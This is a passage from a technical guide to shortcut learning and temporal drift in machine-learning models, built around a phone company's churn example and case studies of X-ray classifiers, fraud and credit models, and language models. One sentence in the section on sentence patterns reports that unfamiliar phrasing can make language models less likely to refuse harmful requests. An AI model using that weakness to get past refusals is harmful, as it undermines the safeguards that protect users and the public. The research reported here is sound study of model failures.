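A team can sometimes avoid waiting for later records by testing in a place where the condition never applied. If the phone company's network failure did not affect one region, the company can train the model on the other regions and test it there immediately. Nobody in that region has the code, so the test shows how well the model predicts without it, but can't show that the code will later push its predictions in the wrong direction.

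In a well-known test of this kind, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. In three of five such comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals.

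About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so Mount Sinai supplied more than 90% of the pneumonia cases but only roughly a quarter of the pooled images. Ranking the images only by where they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. The networks could identify an image's source almost perfectly, so they could have used it as a shortcut, which would work on any random split of the pooled images but fail on images from Indiana. The source of an X-ray isn't a temporary condition, but testing where the relation doesn't hold is the remedy in both cases.

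A model can also take a shortcut by recognising individual people. In the fraud contest, the payment company Vesta labelled a payment as fraud once the cardholder had reported it, and gave the same label to later payments linked to the same account, email or billing address. As a result, 96.9% of clients with at least two payments had only legitimate ones in the data, 2.9% had only fraudulent ones and 0.2% had both. A model could score well on clients it had seen just by recognising them. But the winners worked out that 68.2% of the clients in the final test data were not in the training data, so they also trained models on 80% of the clients and tested them on the other 20%.

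### How much results change on later data

Many standard research datasets lack the timestamps needed for a time-ordered test. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare models for tabular data in *TabReD*. They judged that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had timestamps. They then assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, delivery times and whether shoppers would redeem an offer.

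To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-ordered splits and three random ones of the same size for each dataset. They trained four types of model, each from 15 random starting points. For most datasets, XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the time-ordered splits than on the random ones. The researchers suggest XGBoost may do well on random splits partly because it uses information tied to time. A model that looks up similar past cases also seemed better on random splits than in the main comparison, which used time-ordered splits.

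XGBoost still had one of the best average ranks on the time-ordered tests, so teams needn't give up decision trees because of these results. The results also don't show which columns are responsible, so ordinary drift could explain them as well as temporary patterns could.

Rubachev and colleagues report that changes over time reduced performance by 20% on average on Wild-Time (Yao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier collection of five datasets, most of them not tables. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021) used more than five million records from a Polish credit bureau. For most models, scores on training data and on held-out data from the same period differed by only about 0.001, but every model scored clearly lower on later data. The random forests had scored best but fell the most, so another type of model then scored highest.

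Lenders therefore can't assume that the best model today will be the best next year. In *Forecasting Out-Of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether models that use one bank's data or models that use the whole financial system's data will do better on later loans.

Results on later data also depend more on chance in training. Tan added a set of features to a mortgage model and trained it with ten combinations of random seeds. When training and test loans came from the same years, the features raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.014 every time. When the training loans came from the housing boom and the test loans from 2007 to 2009, the change in AUC ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018. A team that trained the model only once could have concluded either that the features helped or that they hurt. Averaging the predictions of five models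 gave a gain of 0.015 to 0.021 on the 2007 to 2009 loans.

#### The cost of leaving out the newest records

A time-ordered split keeps the newest records out of training, although they probably resemble the future most. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured how much this harms performance on the same eight industrial datasets. They kept the final test period fixed and changed only how they divided the earlier records between training and *validation*, the set used to choose between versions of a model.

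Choosing the validation records at random improved the final results by an average of 2.17% over the usual time-ordered choice. Separate experiments suggested that this improvement came mainly from training on newer data. But the results also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation 154% higher on average. Cai and Ye then took the validation records from the oldest part of the data and trained on the newest. This improved the results by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

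The final test was always on later records, so this is not an argument for random test sets. The proposed split also assumes that data change at an even pace, so that predicting backwards is about as hard as predicting forwards. A batch of contracts that ends in a known month breaks that assumption. The phone company would do better to use time-ordered tests to find and deal with temporary patterns, then retrain the chosen model on all its records, including the newest.

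### Testing one feature at a time

A test of the whole model can show that something stopped working without showing which column is to blame. The IEEE-CIS winners used a simple test to find out. They trained a small model on a single feature, using only the first month of the training data, and measured its AUC on that month and on the last month, five months later. They repeated this for every feature. 김현우's post gives four of the results:

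| Feature | AUC in the first month | AUC in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C7 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| M4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| id_38 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The features C7 and M4 are each useful by themselves in both months, while C3 is useful in neither. The model trained on id_38 did worse than guessing in the last month. About 5% of the features had a similar problem.

According to NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud*, the team tested 242 features and removed 19. One of the winners, who worked at NVIDIA, built an XGBoost model with 216 features that had an AUC of 0.9363 when trained on the first 75% of the data and tested on the last 25%. The winners report that removing the 19 features improved the model, but they don't say by how much. Vesta had hidden the meaning of most columns, so the winners couldn't trace id_38 to a rule or an event. Its reversal could be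 due to a temporary pattern or to some other change in who was paying.

Anyone who reuses the published code should change the order of two lines. The code replaces the full table with the first month's rows before it selects the last month's rows, so the second selection is empty.

The contract code would narrowly fail this test, since its AUC was 0.49 a year later. NVIDIA describes the rule as removing features whose AUCs were not above 0.5, so a code whose AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.51 would have stayed in despite losing almost all its predictive value. The size of the drop is a better warning than the final AUC, though even the drop understates a reversal in a feature as rare as the code.

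The test can also reject a useful feature, because a column that helps only in combination with another may have an AUC of 0.5 by itself. The winners therefore removed the weak features and then checked whether the whole model's AUC rose or fell on later data. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a feature will help the whole model, which may use it differently from a model trained on that feature alone.

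### Telling old records from new

Another check, called *adversarial validation*, doesn't need outcomes. The team mixes old and new records and trains a classifier to tell which period each one came from. An AUC near 0.5 means the periods look alike, and an AUC near 1 means the classifier can almost always tell them apart. The team then looks at which columns the classifier used.

A high AUC can be misread as a change in fraud when it is the clients who have changed. When the IEEE-CIS winners tried to separate training from test payments using 53 columns, the AUC was 0.999. They concluded that the clients had changed, because the columns that best separated the periods were those that helped to identify a client, such as the card number field, the address and the day the card was first used.

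Those columns were also valuable. The winners used them to group payments by client and gave the model summaries of each group. In the team's own tests, adding the client groups raised the AUC of an earlier version of one member's model from 0.924 to 0.938. If the team had dropped every column that revealed a payment's date, it would have lost some of its best information.

The phone company's data show the opposite mistake. About 10% of the old records have the contract code and 6% of the new ones do, so the code separates the two periods with an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.10 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.52. The monthly bill could separate them almost perfectly once the new price list starts in January 2026. The team would therefore see a strong warning about the bill and almost none about the code. Yet if every price rises by the same percentage, the bill still ranks customers in the same order, although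 a decision tree with a fixed cut-off would need adjusting.

Adversarial validation detects only changes in the mix of inputs, so the team can use it to decide which columns to look at. The team needs the single-feature test, with outcomes from both periods, to decide which columns to remove.

Even the date can be a useful feature if the patterns tied to it repeat. For example, if a restaurant is busy every Friday, a model can apply what it learns from past Fridays to later ones. Cai and Ye gave neural networks the time of each record in several forms. A plain number lowered performance by 0.05% on average, and separate columns for the year, month, day and so on lowered it by 0.39%. A form that let the networks learn daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, plus a trend, raised it by 0.54%.

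Letting a model learn a trend over time is less safe. In one of Tan's experiments, a mortgage model weighed past payments differently depending on the calendar date. This raised the AUC by 0.013 and 0.015 in two runs on test loans from the same years as the training loans, but lowered it by 0.021 and 0.046 on loans from the financial crisis. The model had learned a trend during the boom and extended it, but the actual risk peaked with loans from 2007 and then fell.

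### A contest that scored stability

In 2024, the consumer lender Home Credit ran a Kaggle contest that rewarded models for staying accurate. Entrants predicted which borrowers would default, and the scoring program calculated a Gini coefficient for each week of test data. This is 2 × AUC − 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. (It is not the Gini impurity that decision trees use.) Ali Medina and Kong (2024), in *Predicting Loan Default*, the slides of a student team that took part, give the formula:

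score = mean weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × s

Here a is the slope of a straight line fitted to the weekly values, and s is the standard deviation of their distances from that line. A negative slope lowers the score, while a positive slope has no effect on it.

Entrants soon found that they could raise the score by making a model's earlier predictions worse. For example, a model whose Gini falls evenly from 0.62 to 0.58 over 21 weeks has a mean of 0.60 and a slope of −0.002, so it scores 0.60 − 0.176 = 0.424. Adding noise to the predictions for the earlier weeks until the Gini is 0.58 in every week brings the slope to zero and raises the score to 0.58, although the model is now worse in every week except the last.

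*Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, a Chinese data-science blog post by Coggle数据科学 from February 2024, describes the trick of doing worse in the first half of the test period. Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, one entrant's account of the contest, reports that some participants used the flaw by adjusting their predictions on the test data to cancel the penalty for a falling slope.

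The organisers paused the scoring. They announced that they would extend the contest and change the test data so that models had access only to past data, as they would in real use. They also considered other formulas, including the mean weekly Gini minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The student team's late-April slides still give the original formula.

A company's own staff have little reason to cheat, but the flaw could affect them too. If they try thousands of model versions and keep the one with the best stability score, they may pick one that scores well only because it does badly in the early weeks. They would see this immediately in a plot of the weekly Gini values. If they want a single number, the Gini in the most recent weeks is closer to what they need to know.

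The formula has two other weaknesses. Multiplying the slope by 88 also multiplies any chance variation in it. When Tan added new features to models of Home Credit's data and tested them on later weeks, the score rose by 0.22 to 0.30, but even gains that large were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single score also doesn't show why a model did badly. The student team's neural network scored 0.577 on its training data and 0.111 on test data. Most of that drop came from the network being poor at ranking new borrowers in general (its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.59), rather than from a decline over time.

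### Good averages and failing subgroups

Models that do better on old data usually do better on new data, even if all of them lose some accuracy. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*. It doesn't always hold, so the phone company can't choose a model only by its score on a random split.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT have shown how an average can hide exceptions. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ranked them by accuracy there. They then applied the models to data from a second setting and searched for groups of cases that the top-ranked models tended to get wrong. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, and Jarvis describes it in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

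They found such groups in chest X-rays, tissue samples from cancer patients and hate-speech detection. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average results there were good. This could happen for 6% to 75% of new cases, depending on the dataset. In the X-ray data, models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with an enlarged heart or conditions of the lung lining.

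The method looks for cases that break the general rule, so it will probably find some, and some of the groups it finds may be due to chance. The researchers separated out the cases that models got most wrong, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with cases that are simply hard. Chance is also unlikely to explain the larger shares. Still, a hospital that finds a group this way should check it on new patients before choosing a different model.

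The two findings are compatible, as some invented results for the phone company show. Suppose that model A does better than model B on the old data, and that a year later they do as follows:

| | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 94,000 customers without the code | 97% | 96% |
| 6,000 customers with the code | 85% | 96% |
| All customers | 96.3% | 96.0% |

Model A is still more accurate on average, so accuracy on the line holds. But it is 11 points worse for customers with the code, because it learned more about them from a period that has ended.

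The MIT researchers had to search for their groups, but the phone company can find likely ones in its events calendar. Each event affected certain customers, and the team can report results for those customers separately.

### Language models that have read about the test period

All of these tests assume that the model learned nothing from the test period. This may be false for a language model, because its training text can cover that period. Suppose an analyst in 2026 gives the model a company announcement from 2019 and asks whether the share price will rise. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the training text often includes both the original news and later articles about the market's reaction. The model can then learn that a loan announcement was followed by a sharp rise in the share price, and repeat this as if it were a forecast. Using point-in-time data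 in the analyst's database can't prevent this, because the later information is already in the model.

*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect with families of models whose training text stops at different years. In the fair version of the test, a model scores each year's headlines after reading text only up to the year before. In the other version, the latest model in the family scores the headlines from every year. These are the results for predicting share returns, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), along with the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk:

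| Model | Return, fair test | Return, latest model | Sharpe ratio, fair test | Sharpe ratio, latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Knowledge of later events raised the measured return by 10% to 64%. Part of this gain could have come from the latest models being better in other ways. Returns were also positive in tests without that knowledge, so hindsight does not explain the whole result.

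*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tries to remove remembered outcomes from existing models. Its method finds a prompt that brings out what a model has memorised about past prices, then reduces the influence of that memory on the model's answers. The method was tested on five models and the shares of five very large companies. For the model with the largest correction, the average simulated return over the period covered by its training data fell by 67.1%. In 2025, outside that period, the returns of the three larger models stayed within $8,000 of their uncorrected values. This suggests that the method mostly reduced the influence of memory and left other skills alone, though five companies are a small sample, and very famous ones are probably the easiest to remember.

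Another approach is to hide company names and dates. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems based on language models, describes tests of whether "blindfolded" models can still trade. If a model's profits disappear when the names and dates are hidden, they probably came from memory. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a famous company from its products, and a name can carry information that a trader could properly have used at the time.

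The cleanest test uses only events from after the model's training text ends, but there may be few of them. The phone company might want a language model to predict from its call notes who will leave. If the model's training text included news about the rival's campaign of March 2025, the company could not test the model fairly on that month and would need more recent notes. If the company later switched to a newer language model, it would have to start collecting test cases again.

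## Finding out what a trained model relies on

A test on later records can show that a model has lost accuracy, but only after the temporary condition has ended. The phone company can inspect its model before then. It knows from the column register that the contract code is a risk, so it needs to find out whether the trained model uses it.

A correlation in the data isn't enough to show that a model relies on a pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten wording patterns that correlated with the labels in a standard set of sentence pairs. It found that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, relied on six.

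### Shuffling a column

The quickest test is to shuffle one column of the test data without retraining the model. The team shuffles the contract codes among customers, so that each customer has a random customer's code, and measures how far the AUC falls. Shah and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping digits among their test pictures.

Suppose the phone company's model uses only the contract code and whether a customer has complained. In the training period, 1,000 customers had the code and complained, and half of them left. Given the earlier totals, the leaving rate was 39% for customers with only the code, 17% for those with only a complaint, and 3.7% for those with neither. The model predicts exactly these four rates. A year later, 600 of the remaining 6,000 customers with the code complain, and 72 of those 600 leave. As before, 10,000 customers complain in total, and 2,000 of them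 leave.

| AUC of the same model | Training period | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Data as recorded | 0.764 | 0.636 |
| Contract code shuffled | 0.561 | 0.644 |
| Complaints shuffled | 0.703 | 0.488 |

In the training period, shuffling the code lowers AUC more than three times as much as shuffling complaints does. This shows that the model uses the code, but not whether the code will stay predictive. A year later, shuffling the code slightly improves the ranking, because the real codes now make it worse than random ones do. The team can see that improvement only once it has later outcomes.

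Shuffling also creates records of customers who could not exist, such as one with a contract that started in 2016 and a code introduced in 2023. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's predictions for them may be odd.

### Removing a column and retraining

The team can instead delete the code column, train a new model and compare it with the old one. If complaints are the only column left, the AUC falls from 0.764 to 0.574. This is slightly higher than the 0.561 after shuffling, because the new model was trained without the code, while the old model's predictions still depended on the shuffled codes.

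A real billing table has many more columns, and some of them, called *proxies*, identify nearly the same customers. Suppose that 13,000 contracts were sold in February and March 2023, and that all of them ran for 24 months. They were the 10,000 discounted contracts and the 3,000 ordinary ones that also ended in the training period. Suppose too that a few other customers had the same discount or tariff, and that 5% of these other customers left.

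| What the column shows | Customers | With the code | Left | AUC of this column alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract code | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.70 |
| Contract started in February or March 2023 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 4,750 | 0.73 |
| Discount of $12 a month | 11,000 | 10,000 | 4,050 | 0.70 |
| Tariff sold with the offer | 15,000 | 9,000 | 3,900 | 0.67 |

The start date predicts better than the code because it also picks out the ordinary contracts that ended in those months. If a team deleted the code, the new model would learn the same temporary pattern from the start date, so the problem would remain. AUC would probably not fall, and the team might wrongly conclude that the original model had never depended on the code. In the HARP data, a model could similarly use the loan's owner in place of its date.

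To check for proxies, the team can train a model to predict the deleted column from the remaining columns. Here the start date alone would predict the contract code with an AUC of 0.98. The team can also shuffle all the contract columns together in the original model's data, giving each customer another customer's code, start date, discount and tariff as a block. This measures how much the original model relies on the contract as a whole.

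Retraining measures how well a new model can do without the column, whereas shuffling measures how much the existing model uses it. Two training runs on the same data can also produce models that behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Shuffling an input gives one score for the whole test set. *Attribution* methods divide each individual prediction among the inputs. A common choice is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

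The Shapley calculation starts with the model's average prediction for all customers, then adds one customer's features one at a time. At each step, it averages the predictions for only the customers who match the features added so far, and records how much the average changed. A feature's Shapley value is the change from adding it, averaged over every possible order of the features.

Take a customer with the code and a complaint. In the training period, the average prediction is:

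- 8.5% with nothing revealed
- 40% with only the code revealed
- 20% with only the complaint revealed
- 50% with both revealed

Two features have only two possible orders, so the calculation is short:

code = ½ × [(40 − 8.5) + (50 − 20)] = 30.75 points

complaint = ½ × [(20 − 8.5) + (50 − 40)] = 10.75 points

The two values add up to 41.5 points, which is the difference between this customer's 50% and the average of 8.5%. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

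Like a shuffling score, a Shapley value doesn't show whether a pattern will last. A year later, the old model would still predict a 50% chance of leaving for a customer with the code and a complaint. The code's share of that prediction would be about 32 points if calculated on that year's customers, slightly more than before, even though customers with the code now leave less often than the rest.

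Proxies can also hide the pattern by splitting its importance among several columns. Suppose that five columns describe the contract and any one of them reveals the other four. Each then gets an equal share of the contract's points, 6.25, while the complaint gets 10.25. Complaints would top the list of important columns, although the contract accounts for three times as much of the prediction. A team can avoid this mistake by adding up the values of all columns that the register links to the same contract.

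### Editing one input

A more direct test is to change one thing about a case, keep the rest fixed and see whether the prediction changes. If the company blanks the code of a customer who has not complained, the model's prediction falls from 39% to 3.7%. This shows that the prediction depends on the code, but not whether the customer would be less likely to leave under a different contract.

The edit has to cover all the contract columns, because blanking only the code may change the prediction very little if the model also uses the start date and the discount. A better edit would replace these columns with the values from an ordinary contract that ends on the same day. Any change in the prediction would then come from what was special about the offer, rather than from the end of the exit fee.

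Text is harder to edit, because removing a word can change what a sentence means. Ravuru and Srivastava used pairs of sentences labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. For each such pattern, one language model rewrote examples to remove it, and another checked that the relation between the sentences was unchanged. The researchers counted a pattern as used only if removing it made the model being tested significantly less likely to predict the associated label. They also tested models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and found several correlated patterns but none that the models used.

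### Comparing errors across subgroups

A team can also look for a shortcut by examining the model's mistakes. The most useful cases are those where the suspicious feature suggests the wrong outcome.

Suppose the phone company calls everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. This includes all the customers with the code and nobody else, so the model now gives the same answers as the crude rule that was right for 89.5% of customers in the training period. Splitting that figure by code and outcome shows where the errors are:

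| | Customers | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| With the code, left | 4,000 | 100% |
| With the code, stayed | 6,000 | 0% |
| Without the code, left | 4,500 | 0% |
| Without the code, stayed | 85,500 | 100% |

The model is wrong about everyone who doesn't fit the pattern. The company could see this as soon as it had the labels for the training period, without waiting another year.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar comparison to decide which patterns are worth testing with edits. They don't treat it as proof, because the cases with a pattern may differ from the others in other ways. The comparison also works only if someone has thought of the right subgroup.

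### The horse classifier

The standard example used to describe a model succeeding for the wrong reason is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Pfungst (1911) found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture.

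Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar trick in an image classifier. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 types of object. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%. On horses, however, the network scored 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

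The researchers then used an attribution method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It works backwards through a model and gives each pixel a share of the output, so the shares can be drawn as a heatmap. For the network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the older model, it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, and that neither the organisers nor the entrants of the contest that used them noticed the tags for many years.

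Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images and confirmed that the older model relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. The older model also classified a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added the tag.

Thousands of heatmaps are too many to study by eye, so the researchers also wrote a program that groups similar ones. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four groups: one focused on horses and riders, one on the wooden hurdles at riding events, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The program also found a shortcut in the better model. The researchers had filled in the borders of pictures to make them square, and the network was using plain blue borders to recognise aeroplanes. They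 had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps for all 20 types of object themselves.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to see what they had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021).

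The 408 training X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single US hospital. A model could therefore take a shortcut and separate the two groups perfectly by any consistent difference between the sources, however trivial. The researchers also built a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays and 96,270 negative ones.

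Models trained on the first dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset. Although the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region, they were not comparable because they came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

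DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The researchers also considered that the first dataset might have contained more obvious cases, since people tend to publish striking images. To test this, they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the gap remained.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and, for comparison, swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters changed the predictions significantly more than swapping the random patches did. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, probably because patients were positioned differently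 in the two sources.

The researchers also warn that testing at other hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can rely on it and still pass the outside test.

This is strong evidence of shortcuts, but not of harm to patients. DeGrave considers clinical use of such models "rare or nonexistent" (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021). At least one had reached several hospitals, though it isn't clear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

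Some tests of this kind examine the data rather than a particular model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each learn to detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays in a new dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. These networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method cannot rule out shortcuts that no network has been trained to detect.

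### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can rely on how a sentence is built rather than on what it means. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions about geography follow one sequence, a model may treat that sequence as a sign that the answer is a place.

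To test this, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern borrowed from another subject:

| Share of correct answers | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 |
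| 7 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The larger models were no more robust. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. When the researchers put random words in the same pattern, the rate fell to 24% or less, so the models did not depend on the pattern alone.

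The researchers also tested models they had not trained. On a task of judging the mood of short messages, with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar patterns to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they can't confirm that the model was trained on that data. The method counts a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. Even a model that was merely erratic would therefore score higher on the "familiar" patterns, so the controlled experiment is much better evidence. Shaib and colleagues also found that borrowed patterns can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

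These models are now old, and the study did not cover models that reason step by step. *CausalFlip* (2026), a set of test questions about cause and effect, deals with a related problem. It found that language models may exploit the phrasing of a question, so it presents each type both as a direct question and as a statement to judge true or false. This is a precaution in test design, not a repeat of the earlier experiment on newer models.

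The phone company could have this problem in its call notes. If staff used standard wording for calls about the network failure, a language model could learn to recognise that wording. Deleting the contract code from the notes would leave the wording in place.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

The tests so far work best when somebody already suspects a feature. Two projects from 2026 automate part of the search.

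Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted shortcuts in recordings. They trained models to recognise five sounds, using clips in which each target sound occurred together with a second one, such as applause with laughter. They then tested the models on clips with and without the second sound. The scores below average the share of target clips and the share of other clips that a model got right:

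| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | What the search reported about the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing |

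Four of the five models had learned the shortcut. The program finds it by silencing short stretches of a clip to see which ones affect the prediction, then keeping only the tenth of the clip that affects it most. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips. The program reports a description only if at least three of the six models support it.

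The program clearly described three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", so a person would have had to listen to the clips to identify it. Using a narrow definition of a false alarm, the researchers report none for the dog model or for five models trained without planted shortcuts. But for the applause model without a planted shortcut, the program also reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Most of those clips did contain crowds, and the explosion was probably a misidentified burst of clapping. Someone who didn't know where the shortcuts were would have had to check all three.

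*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the parts of an image that a model uses as a shortcut. The method compares heatmaps from three models: the one under inspection, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. If the first and third heatmaps are similar in a region, and the second doesn't account for the similarity, the region counts towards the shortcut. The method then groups images with similar maps, because a shortcut may appear in different places in different images.

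The researchers tested this on five datasets in which they had deliberately linked the attribute to the label. When they used the groups to pick the riskiest fifth of a new set of images, those images contained well over a fifth of the model's errors, so the method is useful for deciding which images a person should look at first.

Covering parts of the images gave less consistent results. In one test with birds on land or water backgrounds, covering the areas that the maps linked to the real task lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points. Covering the shortcut areas raised it by 1.1 points but did not narrow the gap between the best and worst subgroups. In tissue samples from different hospitals, covering the shortcut areas lowered accuracy and widened that gap, perhaps because differences in staining affect the whole image. The method also needs someone to name the suspected attribute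 first, so it cannot discover shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of those images to the class linked to the shortcut, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for each of the three signals.

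They then compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for concepts that a user defines, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Heatmaps could reveal the tag if the user looked at images that contained it. They were much less useful for the blur, or when the user saw only images without the shortcut. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model was normal and didn't use it, which could lead a team to reject a sound model.

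In the second part of the study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model of dog breeds for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

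The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who saw concept scores and had been told about possible shortcuts tended to reject the model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's explanations which kind it was, and tested it on models it had not seen. Guessing would have been right half the time. When it used heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98.7% on another. It often succeeded even with images that didn't contain the shortcut, where a person would see nothing unusual.

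The two results are compatible because the classifier needed dozens of models known to have the same shortcut, and a team with one model and no suspected shortcut has no such examples. Adebayo and colleagues' practical warning still applies until someone builds a tool that works without them.

It probably applies less strongly to tables than to images. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and don't know whether their findings carry over to other data. In the phone company's table, the contract code has a name and would appear in a list of important columns. The closest match to a blurred background is a pattern spread thinly over the start date, the tariff and the discount, none of which looks suspicious by itself. The team would need its register to know that all three came from the same offer.

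## Changing the features or the training so that the model relies less on the pattern

The phone company now knows that its model uses the contract code and that the contracts behind the code will end while the model is in use. It can change the columns it gives the model, or it can change how it trains the model. The options below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Change | What the team needs |
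|---|---|
| Drop the column | The column register, to find related columns |
| Replace it with a column for the underlying mechanism | Outcomes for other people under the same terms |
| Reweight the training records | To know which records have the pattern, and some records that contradict it |
| Retrain only the last layer of a neural network | A small set of records in which the pattern doesn't predict the outcome |
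| Minimise the loss of the worst group | A group label for every training record |
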